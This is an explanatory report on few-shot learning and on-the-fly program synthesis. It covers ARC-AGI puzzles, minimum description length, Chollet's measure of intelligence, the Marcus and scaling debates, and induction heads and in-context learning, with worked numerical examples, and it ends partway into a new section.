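# Few-shot learning and on-the-fly program synthesis: how close AI is to human-level adaptation

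## What are few-shot learning and on-the-fly program synthesis?

Few-shot learning is learning a new task from a handful of examples. Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a computer program that satisfies given examples or requirements. It happens on the fly when a system builds the program while working on the task, rather than in advance during training. People do something like both every day. *Generalizing from a Few Examples* (2019), a survey of the field, contrasts AI systems that owed their successes to large-scale data with a child who can find a stranger in a large collection of photos after seeing only a few photos of that person. A later survey, *Learning from Few Examples* (2022), defines few-shot learning as the ability of machine learning models to generalise from few training examples, and calls it one-shot learning when there is only one.

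Many researchers held that AI would not reach human level until it had both abilities. The best-known tests of them are the ARC-AGI series (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence), which the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019 and the ARC Prize Foundation now runs. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the test taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and has to apply the same change to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games with no instructions or stated goal, as the foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). All three are designed to require only core knowledge, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* defines as the mental building blocks that people have from birth or acquire very early, such as the notion of an object.

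### A puzzle with two examples

ARC-AGI puzzles use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells, in ten colours. The puzzle below has the same form but is small enough to solve by hand. Digits stand for colours, and 0 for an empty cell.

```
Example 1                Example 2

1 0 0       0 0 2        0 1 0       0 2 0
0 0 0   ->  0 0 0        0 0 3   ->  3 0 0
0 0 3       3 0 0        0 0 0       0 0 0
```

In Example 1, the coloured cell in the top left moves to the top right and changes from 1 to 2, while the 3 moves from the bottom right to the bottom left. Either mirroring the grid left to right or rotating it a quarter-turn clockwise, then recolouring 1 as 2, produces this result. Of the eight ways to flip or rotate a square onto itself, including leaving it unchanged, only these two move both cells to the correct corners, and there is no reason to prefer either from Example 1 alone.

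Example 2 separates them. Rotation would put the 2 in the middle of the right-hand column and the 3 in the middle of the bottom row, which is not what happened. Mirroring puts both cells where they belong. So the mirror rule survives, and a solver can apply it to a grid that it has not seen:

```
New input                Answer under the mirror rule

0 0 0                    0 0 0
3 0 0                    0 0 3
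0 1 0                    0 2 0
```

Other rules also fit both examples, though most people would stop at this one. In each example, the 1 is the highest coloured cell, so the rule might be to mirror the grid and paint the highest coloured cell 2, whatever its original colour. On the new input, that rule turns the 3 into a 2 and leaves the 1 alone. Neither example contains a 4, so they don't show what a 4 should become.

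Counting the possible rules shows how general this problem is. There are a billion ways to fill a 3x3 grid using ten colours, and a rule, in the widest sense, is any table that assigns an output grid to each of them. Two examples fill in two lines of the table. For any other input, each of the billion possible outputs is correct under the same number of the remaining tables. The no-free-lunch theorem of machine learning is based on this reasoning. *7.6 Limitations*, a section of the online AI textbook at artint.info, explains that if we compare any two prediction methods, even if one guesses at random, each does better on unseen cases for an equal number of the functions that fit the training examples.

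A learner can therefore learn from a few examples only if it treats some rules as more likely than others before it sees the examples. Machine learning researchers call such a prior assumption an inductive bias. A person who solves the puzzle assumes, without noticing, that a coloured cell is an object that can move, that a flip is a natural operation, and that colours matter more than a cell's rank from the top. ARC Prize restricts its tests to core knowledge so that people and machines start from comparable assumptions and developers cannot build the answer into an AI system as specialised knowledge.

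### Programs, and the preference for short ones

A program is a list of exact instructions that a computer can follow to turn an input into an output. The mirror rule, "mirror, then recolour 1 as 2", is a very small program. *Program Synthesis* (Gulwani, Polozov and Singh, 2017) describes a program synthesiser by the kind of requirement it accepts, the space of programs it searches, and its search method. In the puzzle, the requirement is a pair of examples. Examples are easy to give but ambiguous, and practical systems faced this problem long before the current language models. Flash Fill, a feature of Microsoft Excel, writes small text-editing programs from examples the user types. Millions of the programs available to it may fit a single example that turns "John Smith" into "Smith, J.", and Gulwani and colleagues observe that most of them don't do what the user meant.

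The number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length, so designers often narrow the search with a domain-specific language, a small programming language whose operations suit one kind of problem. The language has to be able to express the tasks that will come up while keeping the number of programs small enough to search. Its operations also build in assumptions about which rules are likely. Including an operation for mirroring makes mirror rules easy to find, but if no combination of operations can express a rule, the search can't find it however many examples the user supplies.

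Among the programs that remain, the usual preference is for the shortest. The best-developed version of this idea is the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. Broadly, according to *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019), the best explanation of some data is the one that gives the shortest description of them. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives the simplest form as a sum to minimise:

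L(H) + L(D|H)

Here L(H) is the length in bits of the hypothesis H, and L(D|H) is the length in bits of the data D when described using H. If a rule fits the data perfectly, there is nothing more to describe, but if it fits badly, correcting its errors takes extra bits.

The puzzle is small enough to calculate how many bits each rule takes. Suppose a toy language has eight operations, so naming one takes 3 bits, and naming one of ten colours takes 4. We assume the learner already has the input grids and needs to describe only the outputs, and we ignore the few bits that mark where a description ends. "Mirror" takes 3 bits and "recolour 1 as 2" takes 3 + 4 + 4 = 11, so the mirror rule takes 14. The rotation rule also takes 14, so the two are tied after Example 1. Both are shorter than copying out the output grid cell by cell, which takes 9 × 4 = 36 bits.

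After Example 2, the mirror rule still takes 14 bits. The rotation rule now gets four cells wrong, and each correction takes 4 bits to specify the cell and 4 bits to specify its proper colour, so its total rises to 14 + 32 = 46 bits. Copying out both outputs takes 72 bits, so the mirror rule gives by far the shortest description.

The mirror rule's win depends on the choice of language. If "paint the highest coloured cell", which needs a single colour after it, replaced one of the toy language's unused operations, the rival rule from earlier would take only 3 + 3 + 4 = 10 bits. It fits both examples and would now be shorter than the mirror rule, so the principle would select it. A third example in which a 3 sits above the 1, like the new input with its answer filled in, would make the mirror rule win again, because the rival would get two cells wrong and rise to 26 bits. Grünwald makes the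 general point with a theorem that, for any two general-purpose programming languages, the lengths of the shortest programs for the same data differ by at most a constant, which does not grow with the data. The choice of language therefore stops mattering given enough data, but it can decide the outcome when there are only a few examples.

No program can find the shortest description of every data set, as Grünwald explains, so practical versions of the principle use restricted languages in which the search can finish. The shortest program is also not always the most general one. Gulwani and colleagues point out that no program is shorter than one that returns the same constant for every input.

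The evidence that a preference for short rules works is empirical and fairly good. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) contrasts real datasets, which compress very well, with the uniformly random data that the theorem assumes, almost none of which can be compressed significantly. It also reports that GPT-3, an early large language model, favoured number sequences generated by short expressions, and that even language models with random, untrained weights lean towards simplicity. Some ARC-AGI solvers apply this preference directly. Case and Danger describe one, AlexNot, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026). It has no neural network and searches for the programs that best compress a puzzle's examples.

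### Stating the rule or predicting the answer

So far the solver has worked out a rule and then applied it, which is called induction. In transduction, the solver predicts the answer directly and never states a rule. *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) defines the difference formally. An inductive solver looks for a function f such that f(x) = y for every example input x and its output y, and then computes f for the new input. A transductive solver produces the new output from the examples and the new input, without first finding such a function. On the toy puzzle, an inductive solver writes down the mirror rule and runs it, while a transductive solver predicts the sixth grid directly from the other five.

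Language models can work in either style. A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train it on enormous amounts of text split into small units called tokens. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. Further training turns the model into an assistant, or into a reasoning model, which writes out long intermediate reasoning before it answers. The weights usually stay fixed when people use the finished model. The user's text enters the model's context, which is the text the model can use at one time, and the model adds its reply one token at a time. Grids are easy to write in this format. Li and colleagues wrote each cell as one token and each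 row as a line.

They then trained copies of one such model on the same synthetic puzzles, some to write Python programs and others to predict output grids directly. The two kinds had similar overall success but mostly solved different puzzles. Writing programs worked better for exact computation and for rules that combine several concepts, while direct prediction worked better for fuzzier perceptual puzzles. The difference persisted when the researchers retrained the models from other random starting points, so it was not due to chance.

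Induction lets a computer check a candidate program by running it on the examples and discarding it if the outputs are wrong. Direct prediction can't be checked this way, but it always produces an answer. Li and colleagues therefore tried programs first and used prediction only when no program fitted the examples. By the end of 2024, every top-scoring ARC-AGI-1 system combined the two approaches in some way, according to the competition report *ARC Prize 2024* (2024).

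As the toy puzzle shows, a program can pass this check and still be wrong. In Li and colleagues' experiments, about 9% of the programs that fitted all the examples gave the wrong answer on the test input. The problem is larger on harder puzzles. In *The Price of an Explanation*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues (2026) had the reasoning model Gemini 3.5 Flash write programs for 120 ARC-AGI-2 tasks, mostly in a domain-specific language of 91 functions. For 106 of the tasks, they obtained a program that reproduced every example, but their submission was still wrong on at least 38 of those. Almost no program got the test right while failing an example.

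Reasoning models also blur the boundary between the two styles. A model that has to return only a grid may first write "mirror, then recolour" in its intermediate reasoning. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) treat such reasoning as a program in natural language. But a computer cannot run that program against the examples as it can run code, so the model has to do any checking itself.

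### Where adaptation can happen

A system built around a language model can adapt to a new task by changing the model's context, updating its weights, or having it write a program.

The simplest way for a system to adapt is through its context. In in-context learning, someone puts the two examples and the new grid into the prompt, and the model's output depends on them even though its weights don't change. The term also covers learning from text the model adds as it works, such as a failed guess and the reason it failed. The system can use what it learned only while the text stays in the context, unless it saves it to a file and reads it back later.

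Changing the weights during the task is called test-time training. Before answering, the system runs extra gradient descent on the task's own examples, which temporarily specialises the network for that task. Chollet and colleagues describe an extreme case, CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu. It starts from random weights, with no earlier training, and fits a network of only 76,000 parameters to a single puzzle in about 20 minutes. It minimises the puzzle's description length, so the preference for short rules applies here to weights rather than lines of code.

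When the system writes a program, the model can stay unchanged. The new skill is contained in code that a computer can run on the examples. The system can correct this code, keep it, or call it again from a longer program.

These approaches are easy to combine. A model can read the examples in its context, write a program, and revise it after the program's wrong outputs are added to the context. SOAR, a system that Chollet and colleagues also describe, updates the weights as well, by training its language model on records of its own searches for programs. The system in Frieder (2026), *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, relies on context and programs during the test. For the grid puzzles, several copies of the model write and test programs in separate workspaces, and a later stage inspects their solutions and revises the answers. For the games, each copy tests its guesses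 with short runs of actions. It saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files that remain available after a context ends. The system does not train its weights on the test games, although one submission for each test used weights that Frieder had tuned beforehand by reinforcement learning (training by reward).

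## Why were these abilities thought to be missing from AI?

A person who sees one letter of an unfamiliar alphabet can usually recognise it again, even in someone else's handwriting. In 2015, machine learning methods typically needed tens or hundreds of examples to do as well. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum compared people and machines on this problem in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015). They used Omniglot, their collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 writing systems, which records both images and pen strokes.

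In the main test, the participant saw one image of a new character and had to find another drawing of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. Guessing would be wrong 95% of the time. People were wrong 4.5% of the time, and the researchers' program-learning model was wrong 3.3% of the time. A convolutional network, the leading kind of neural network for recognising images, had an error rate of 13.5%, and another network, designed for one-shot comparisons, had an error rate of 8.0%.

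The researchers' model treats a character as a small program for drawing it. The program specifies the strokes, the shorter movements that make up each stroke, and where each stroke starts relative to the others. It includes some randomness, so running it twice gives two slightly different drawings, as when a person writes the same character twice. Given one image, the model searches for the programs most likely to have drawn it. It then refits them to each of the 20 candidates and picks the candidate they fit best. The researchers had set the model's probabilities beforehand by fitting it to 30 other alphabets.

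The researchers also removed parts of the model to see which ones mattered. Its error rate rose to 14.0% when it had to draw every character in a single stroke and so could not build it from parts, and to 11.0% when it lost some of what it had learned from the other alphabets. The full model needed little of this background. With five alphabets instead of 30, its error rate was still only about 4%, while the convolutional network's rose above 22%.

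People can also draw a letter they have just learned, so the researchers ran what they called visual Turing tests. Judges compared nine new drawings of a character by people with nine by the model, and had to say which were the model's. They were right 52% of the time, barely better than chance, and 59% of the time when they could watch the strokes appear in order. When people and the model invented a new character in the style of a given alphabet, the judges were right 49% of the time.

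The study is good evidence that a machine can learn a concept from one example by working out a program, but weaker evidence that neural networks can't learn from one example. The researchers built the idea of a pen stroke into their model and fitted it to recorded strokes as well as images, whereas they pretrained the networks on images alone. Some of the model's lead may therefore come from extra information about handwriting. The model also did not represent symmetry, parallel lines, or the fact that the crossbar of a 7 is optional.

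### Recognising patterns and building models

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) generalised the argument. It distinguishes recognising patterns, which may be enough to predict a label or a reward, from building a model of how something works. People can use such a model to explain, imagine and plan, including for goals that nobody trained them on. Lake and colleagues think people can build models quickly because they start with basic intuitions about physical objects and other people's goals. People also make new ideas out of familiar parts and get better at learning with each task.

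"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" uses Frostbite as its main example, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. A neural network called DQN trained on about 924 hours of play and scored less than a tenth as much as a professional gamer who had practiced for about two hours. Later versions reached up to 96% of the gamer's score, but they also needed a lot of play. One that eventually reached 83% still scored close to random play after two hours. Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and then matched the professional after practicing for at most 20 minutes.

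People can also change goals easily. Anyone who understands Frostbite can immediately try for the lowest possible score, or try to beat a friend by only a few points. DQN would have needed retraining for each new goal.

A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair because the human players had years of relevant experience and the network started from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was another way of putting their point, since people never start from scratch. This is a strong reply for the networks of 2016, but it may not hold for later ones. If people learn quickly because of what they already know, a network might get similar knowledge from enough varied training data, without anyone designing it in. Lake and colleagues didn't rule this out. They wrote that their ingredients mattered whether people were born with them or learned them, and that future networks might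 learn some of them too.

### Chollet's measure of intelligence

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of a machine's intelligence, because developers can produce skill with built-in knowledge or training data. OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it. As an extreme case, Chollet described a lookup table that stores good moves for very many situations and handles a new situation by copying the move from the most similar stored one. With unlimited data, such a table could master any video game but would be useless for anything else.

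He therefore defined a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". This efficiency depends on how much the system knew at the start (priors), how much relevant new information it received while learning (experience), and how much the task differs from its training examples (generalization difficulty).

To put numbers on these, Chollet uses the length of the shortest program that produces something, written H. Let S be the shortest program that is good enough at the task, K the system before training, and R the shortest program that does perfectly on the training examples. H(S|K) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when K is available for free. In slightly simplified notation:

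```
Priors:                     P  = [H(S) - H(S|K)] / H(S)
Experience:                 E  = sum over steps t of
                                 [H(S|K_t) - H(S|K_t, d_t)] / H(S)
Generalization difficulty:  GD = H(S|R, K) / H(S)
```

K_t is the system at step t of training, and d_t is the data it receives at that step. P is thus the share of the solution that the system had from the start, and E is the share that the data could have added, summed over all the steps. GD is the share still missing for someone who has both the original system and the simplest rule that fits the training examples. (Chollet's text describes GD as the share that these explain, but his formula gives the share they leave unexplained.)

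Generalization difficulty (GD) is zero if the simplest rule that fits the examples also works on the test. The toy puzzle had a GD of zero until its language included "paint the highest coloured cell", which made the wrong rule the shortest. Chollet concludes that a system which always picks the simplest rule consistent with its data can do well only on tasks where GD is zero, which limits the usefulness of preferring short programs.

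The full measure is:

```
I = average over tasks of [ w × θ × sum over C of p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]
```

Here θ is the level of skill required and w is the value of having that skill. C is a course of training that gets the system to θ, and p(C) is its probability. Courses that don't reach θ add nothing to the score. A system scores highly if it reaches the required skill on valuable tasks that demand a lot of generalization, while starting with little knowledge and learning from little data.

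Suppose two systems reach the same skill on one task, and w, θ and the probability of success all equal 1. Both start with a fifth of the solution (P = 0.2) and get the same examples, which leave half of it unexplained (GD = 0.5). The fast learner absorbs the examples in one pass, so its experience is 0.3. The slow learner needs many passes, and the sum counts the same information again until the system absorbs it, so its experience is 1.8. The fast learner scores 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1 and the slow one scores 0.5 / (0.2 + 1.8) = 0.25, although an ordinary test would rate them equally. A third system whose developers wrote in the whole solution would get the same test result, but its GD would be zero, and so would its intelligence on this task.

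Real systems with similar accuracy can also differ greatly in efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC-AGI solvers, reports gaps of more than a thousandfold. But the survey compares performance with cost, while Chollet's formula counts only information. He treats the efficient use of computing, time and energy as separate measures.

Nobody can calculate the formula for a real system. As with minimum description length, no program can compute H in every case. The calculation would also need the shortest adequate solution to every task in the scope and a full description of the learner before training, which for a person would mean describing a brain. Chollet also accepts that the values of the tasks are subjective.

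Chollet's practical substitute is to compare only systems with similar priors, on tasks that are new to both the systems and their developers. He designed the original ARC test to do this, but he listed its failure to quantify generalization difficulty as a weakness. No one had shown that a high score predicted success at anything else, either. An ARC score is therefore still a measure of skill, though under conditions meant to make that skill hard to gain through built-in knowledge or extensive training. Developers who train a system on large numbers of similar puzzles undermine those conditions. Chollet expected a human-level ARC solver to be able to learn a wide range of human tasks from demonstrations, but warned that this "may well prove fully incorrect".

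Other writers have questioned the definition itself. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is the whole of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that Chollet's approach may end up measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle.

### Stored programs and new ones

Chollet later applied this argument to language models. *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* (2023) compares a language model to a database of millions of small programs, such as one that rewrites a text in the style of Shakespeare. A prompt retrieves a program and runs it. Because the database is continuous, the model can also blend programs that lie close together to produce text that nobody has written before. Chollet didn't think this was enough for a task that needs a new procedure. In the toy puzzle, a model might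 have stored "mirror" and "recolour" and still be unable to work out that it should do one and then the other.

He called this way of working "memorize, fetch, apply" in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, December 2024), his analysis of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. He wrote that this approach can reach any level of skill at any task with enough training data, but can't adapt to novelty. His evidence was that much larger models had barely improved on ARC-AGI-1. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to a comment of his that Willison (2024) reproduces.

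The same comment reported that o3, which OpenAI had trained on the public training tasks, had scored 75.7% on the semi-private set within a compute limit of $10,000, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Chollet did not conclude that language models could compose new procedures after all, but thought o3 appeared to search through possible chains of reasoning, which he regarded as programs in natural language. Earlier models had lacked this ability, he wrote in a passage jyesawtellrickson quotes in *Merry Christmas from OpenAI*, and OpenAI's o series "fixes that". In January 2025 he added, in another passage that Willison reproduces, that passing ARC-AGI-1 showed "non-zero fluid intelligence" but not how close a system was to human intelligence.

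Chollet's own proposal, described in The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, combines neural networks with an explicit search for programs. Neural networks are good at fast, approximate judgements of similarity but less reliable at exact, rule-based steps. A program search is exact, but there are far too many combinations to try. In his design, a neural network picks out promising pieces from a library, and the search assembles them into a program for the task. The system then adds any useful new pieces to the library, which makes later problems easier.

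When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in 2026, Chollet still thought that models had "very low ability to recombine" their knowledge during a test, he said in Fast Company's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*. Before any model had done well, he also said that even a near-perfect score would not mean human-level ability, because the games involve very simple causal models and only minutes of learning. He had expected a leading model to max out the test in about a year, but one did so in half that time, according to a statement that a Hacker News commenter attributes to him.

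### Marcus's case for symbols

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for many years that AI needs explicit symbols, which work like x in algebra. A system with the rule "swap x and y" can apply it to any x and y, even new ones, whereas a network that has learned from examples may apply it reliably only to things like those examples. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises Marcus's view as a call to combine systematic structure with learned representations, which is hard to do by learning from data alone. The paper adds that a neural network may come to reason systematically, but nothing in its design guarantees it. As evidence, it cites the trouble that large neural models have with ARC tasks. That evidence became much weaker within months of the paper's publication in March 2026, though success on a test does not show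 that a network's design guarantees systematic reasoning.

Marcus applied the argument to one model after another. After the release of GPT-2, he wrote that such systems could repeat knowledge but could not follow who did what to whom in a developing story (quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*). He later offered to bet that, within a day of getting access to GPT-4, he and a colleague would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, explained in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* that he wouldn't take the bet because he also expected them to find such failures. He had claimed that particular mistakes would disappear as models improved, which a list of new mistakes does not refute.

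In *GPT 5 overdue overhyped and underwhelming* (August 2025), Marcus counted a weak result on ARC-AGI-2 among GPT-5's disappointments. In December, Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reported that he expected language models to lay foundations for general AI but probably never deliver the revolution developers had promised.

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize announced that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3, or 99% with a different harness (the software that passes a model its observations and carries out its actions). It also reported that Astra kept compact symbolic notes on each game, such as the positions of its parts and what each control did. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this "extraordinarily vindicating". But he said the key question was how robust the ability was, and he expected plenty of trouble with open-ended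 tasks in the real world. He also complained that outsiders knew little about how the system worked.

Astra's notes support Marcus's view that a system does better with an explicit symbolic model of its surroundings. They don't show whether OpenAI designed special machinery for handling symbols or whether Astra learned to write such notes in training. If it learned to, Marcus was right that symbols are useful, but his opponents were right that a system could learn to use them without special machinery.

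### The reply from scaling

Those opponents think that enough training on varied data can itself produce a general few-shot learner. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) made the best-known version of this argument in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, where they describe learning in two loops. In the slow outer loop, a model trains on text and picks up a wide range of skills. In the fast inner loop, called in-context learning, it uses those skills to adapt to the task in its prompt. Because the model has to hold all these skills in its weights, they expected larger models to adapt better.

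To test this, they trained eight models, ranging from 125 million parameters to 175 billion (GPT-3). They tested each model with only an instruction, with one example, and with as many examples as would fit in its context, usually 10 to 100. Across 42 benchmarks, performance improved with size in all three conditions, and it improved fastest with many examples, so larger models were making better use of their prompts. GPT-3 could also use a new word in a sentence after being given one definition.

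These results answer part of Lake and colleagues' criticism. GPT-3 did not start each task from scratch, and it could switch tasks without retraining. But the gains from examples were sometimes modest. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, accuracy was 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. Examples of other questions can't supply the missing facts, so they probably helped mainly by showing what kind of answer to give. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from its prompt or recognises one from its training, which is the point Chollet disputes. They also found that GPT-3 did poorly on some reading and inference tasks even with examples.

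A network might also compose procedures internally without writing a program. This idea is much older than language models. Lake and colleagues describe connectionism, a school of thought that treats rules, grammars and programs as useful but potentially misleading descriptions of what many simple units do together. Early networks behaved as if they had learned a rule for the English past tense, or the physics of a balance beam. So a lack of visible code does not show that a network has no procedure. But a network can also seem to follow a rule because it approximates the rule well on familiar inputs. Researchers can tell the difference only by testing it on inputs unlike its training data.

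### What would count against each side

The sceptics' view would be hard to defend if a network with no special machinery for symbols and no separate program search learned unfamiliar tasks from as few examples as people need. The test would be fairest if the network had to answer without writing anything down first, because Chollet counts written reasoning as program search and Marcus welcomes written notes as symbolic models. If every success that involves writing supports their view, no score by a reasoning model can be evidence against it.

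The scaling view would be weaker if adaptation stopped improving as models grew. ARC-AGI-1 scores showed this pattern, rising only from 0% to 5% over four years, which is good evidence against the strong claim that predicting more text is enough. The result is compatible with the weaker claim that further training can teach a network to reason its way through new problems, and o3's later success fits that claim. Stronger evidence against it would be a model that does well only after its developers have trained it on similar puzzles, or one that fails when familiar operations appear in a new combination.

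To test whether a model understands a game it has just mastered, researchers could give it a new goal from Lake and colleagues' list for Frostbite, such as getting the lowest possible score or finishing each level at the last possible moment. If it understands how the game works, it should need little or no further practice. Researchers could also test Marcus's reading of Astra by stopping the model from keeping symbolic notes and measuring how much worse it plays. If its play barely changed, the notes would be a record of what it had worked out by other means.

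## How does a language model learn from examples in its prompt?

A language model's weights stay fixed while it answers, so anything it learns from the examples in its prompt has to be in the temporary numbers it calculates as it reads them. Brown and colleagues showed that GPT-3 could learn this way, but not how. To find out, other researchers have examined the calculations inside small models. They have also trained models on artificial tasks, where they know exactly what the model has seen and can calculate the best possible answer.

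### Copying a pattern

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that keep a list of numbers for each token in the context and update it layer by layer. Components called attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head scores how well every earlier token matches a search pattern, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and adds information from the earlier tokens to the current token's list in proportion to their weights. If one earlier token gets nearly all the weight, the head in effect copies information from it.

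*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) explains how two attention heads in different layers can together continue a pattern. Suppose the prompt is "plim 7 zorv 4 plim", with each word or digit a single token. The first head adds to each token a record of the token before it, so the 7 is marked as following "plim". At the final "plim", the second head finds the earlier token with that mark, the 7, and makes 7 more likely as the next token. The paper calls the second head an induction head.

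The two heads together follow the rule "if B followed A before, expect B after A again". The rule works for any A and B, and neither head stores anything about "plim" or 7. This is a very limited form of the kind of rule over variables that Marcus doubted networks would learn reliably from examples.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and measured how much better each one predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, most of this advantage appeared during the short period early in training when induction heads formed. Changing the network's design so that the heads formed at a different time also changed when the advantage appeared. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of this advantage.

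They suspected that similar heads also do a looser kind of matching, in which A and B only have to resemble the earlier pair, and that these heads account for most in-context learning in large models. They rated their evidence for this as correlational. Later work supports part of this hypothesis. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) disabled the induction heads of three language models that had learned to predict artificial sequences from context. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters then did no better than chance. The one with 3 billion got much worse but stayed above chance, so it probably had other ways to use the context. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference.

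Researchers now also have a partial theory of how induction heads form. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer on a minimal task. They found that the training time needed for an induction head to appear grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context makes it take about four times as long.

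Copying can't solve the toy puzzle from the start of this report, because the answer grid isn't in the prompt. Looser matching might link 1 in the inputs to 2 in the outputs, but the model also has to work out the mirroring.

### Recognising a task or fitting a new one

Two older theories try to explain more than copying. Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues proposed in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) that a model uses the examples to infer which task it is facing, out of those implicit in its training data. It starts with some probability for each task, raises the probability of those that predict the examples well, and answers accordingly. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues proposed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022) that the layers of a transformer can carry out gradient descent on the examples. This improves a small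 temporary model of the task from layer to layer, held in the numbers the network calculates, while the network's own weights stay the same.

Linear regression, which fits a straight line to points, is simple enough to compare these ideas by hand. Suppose y = wx plus some random noise with a variance of 0.25, and the prompt gives three points and asks for a fourth:

```
x:    1      2     -1      3
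y:   1.5    4.5    -2      ?
```

Suppose first that a model was trained only on lines with a slope w of 1 or 3, equally often. A slope of 1 misses the three points by 0.5, 2.5 and 1, and the squared errors add up to 7.5. For a slope of 3, the total is 5.5. Bayes' rule weights each slope by exp(-total / (2 × 0.25)), so a slope of 3 gets about 55 times the weight of a slope of 1. The average slope is 2.96 and the prediction is 8.9. A slope of 2 would fit far better, with a total of 0.5, but the model gives it no weight because no line in its training data had that slope.

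If every slope is possible and values near zero are more likely (a bell curve with a variance of 1), the best estimate comes from a formula called ridge regression:

```
w = sum of xy / (sum of x² + noise variance)
  = (1.5 + 9 + 2) / (1 + 4 + 1 + 0.25)
  = 12.5 / 6.25 = 2           prediction at x = 3:  6
```

Gradient descent gets close to the same answer in steps. Start with a slope of 0 and, at each step, add 0.1 times the sum of x(y - wx) over the three points:

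```
Step             0      1      2      3     ...   limit
Slope            0     1.25   1.75   1.95         2.08
Prediction       0     3.75   5.25   5.85         6.25
```

The limit is slightly above the ridge answer because this version has no preference for small slopes.

The first step also shows why attention is suited to this. Its prediction of 3.75 equals 0.1 times the sum of the three y values, each multiplied by its own x and by the new x of 3. An attention head similarly adds up information from earlier tokens, weighting each by how well it matches the current one. Von Oswald and colleagues worked out weights that make one simplified attention layer perform exactly this step, and the layers they trained on regression problems made nearly the same predictions. Their simplification left out the operation that makes the attention weights add up to 1, so the exact match does not hold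 for ordinary language models.

The two theories are compatible because gradient descent is a procedure, while Bayesian inference describes the answer a good procedure should reach. This is why the numbers above nearly agree. The more important question for adaptation is whether the model can infer slopes that were not in its training data.

### How many tasks does a model need to see?

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), Garg, Tsipras and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on prompts that each contained examples of a newly drawn function. After training on linear functions, a transformer could use the examples in its prompt to predict the values of an unseen linear function about as accurately as least squares, the standard method. Other transformers learned small decision trees and two-layer neural networks from examples. But these transformers had an unlimited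 supply of new functions to train on, which no developer has for real tasks.

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on a limited number of different regression tasks and varied that number. Each task had eight slopes instead of one, and each prompt gave up to 16 examples. They compared each transformer with two ideal solvers. One was restricted to the training tasks, like the model above that was restricted to slopes of 1 and 3, and the other used ridge regression.

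With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the first solver. It did very well on those tasks and badly on new ones, much as Chollet's "memorize, fetch, apply" would predict. As the number of tasks rose, it behaved more like ridge regression. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, more practice on the same tasks made the transformer rely more on recognising them, whereas above it the extra practice made it better at new ones.

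The transformer had ample opportunity to memorise its training tasks. In the main experiment, it was trained on each of 32,768 tasks about 3,900 times, with fresh numbers each time. It still learned the general method, even though a solver built only for those tasks would have scored slightly better on the training objective.

Larger networks needed more tasks to reach the threshold. Weight decay, which keeps weights small during training, reduced the number needed. The effect of size complicates Brown and colleagues' expectation that larger models adapt better, since a larger network may also need more varied data before it stops relying on recognition.

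The experiment is strong evidence that a transformer can learn a task it has never seen, at least when the task belongs to a familiar family. Every new task was still a linear regression, so even finding the new slopes perfectly would not show that a transformer could discover that a relationship is curved. Nobody knows how to count the "tasks" in a large language model's training text.

### Combining new words

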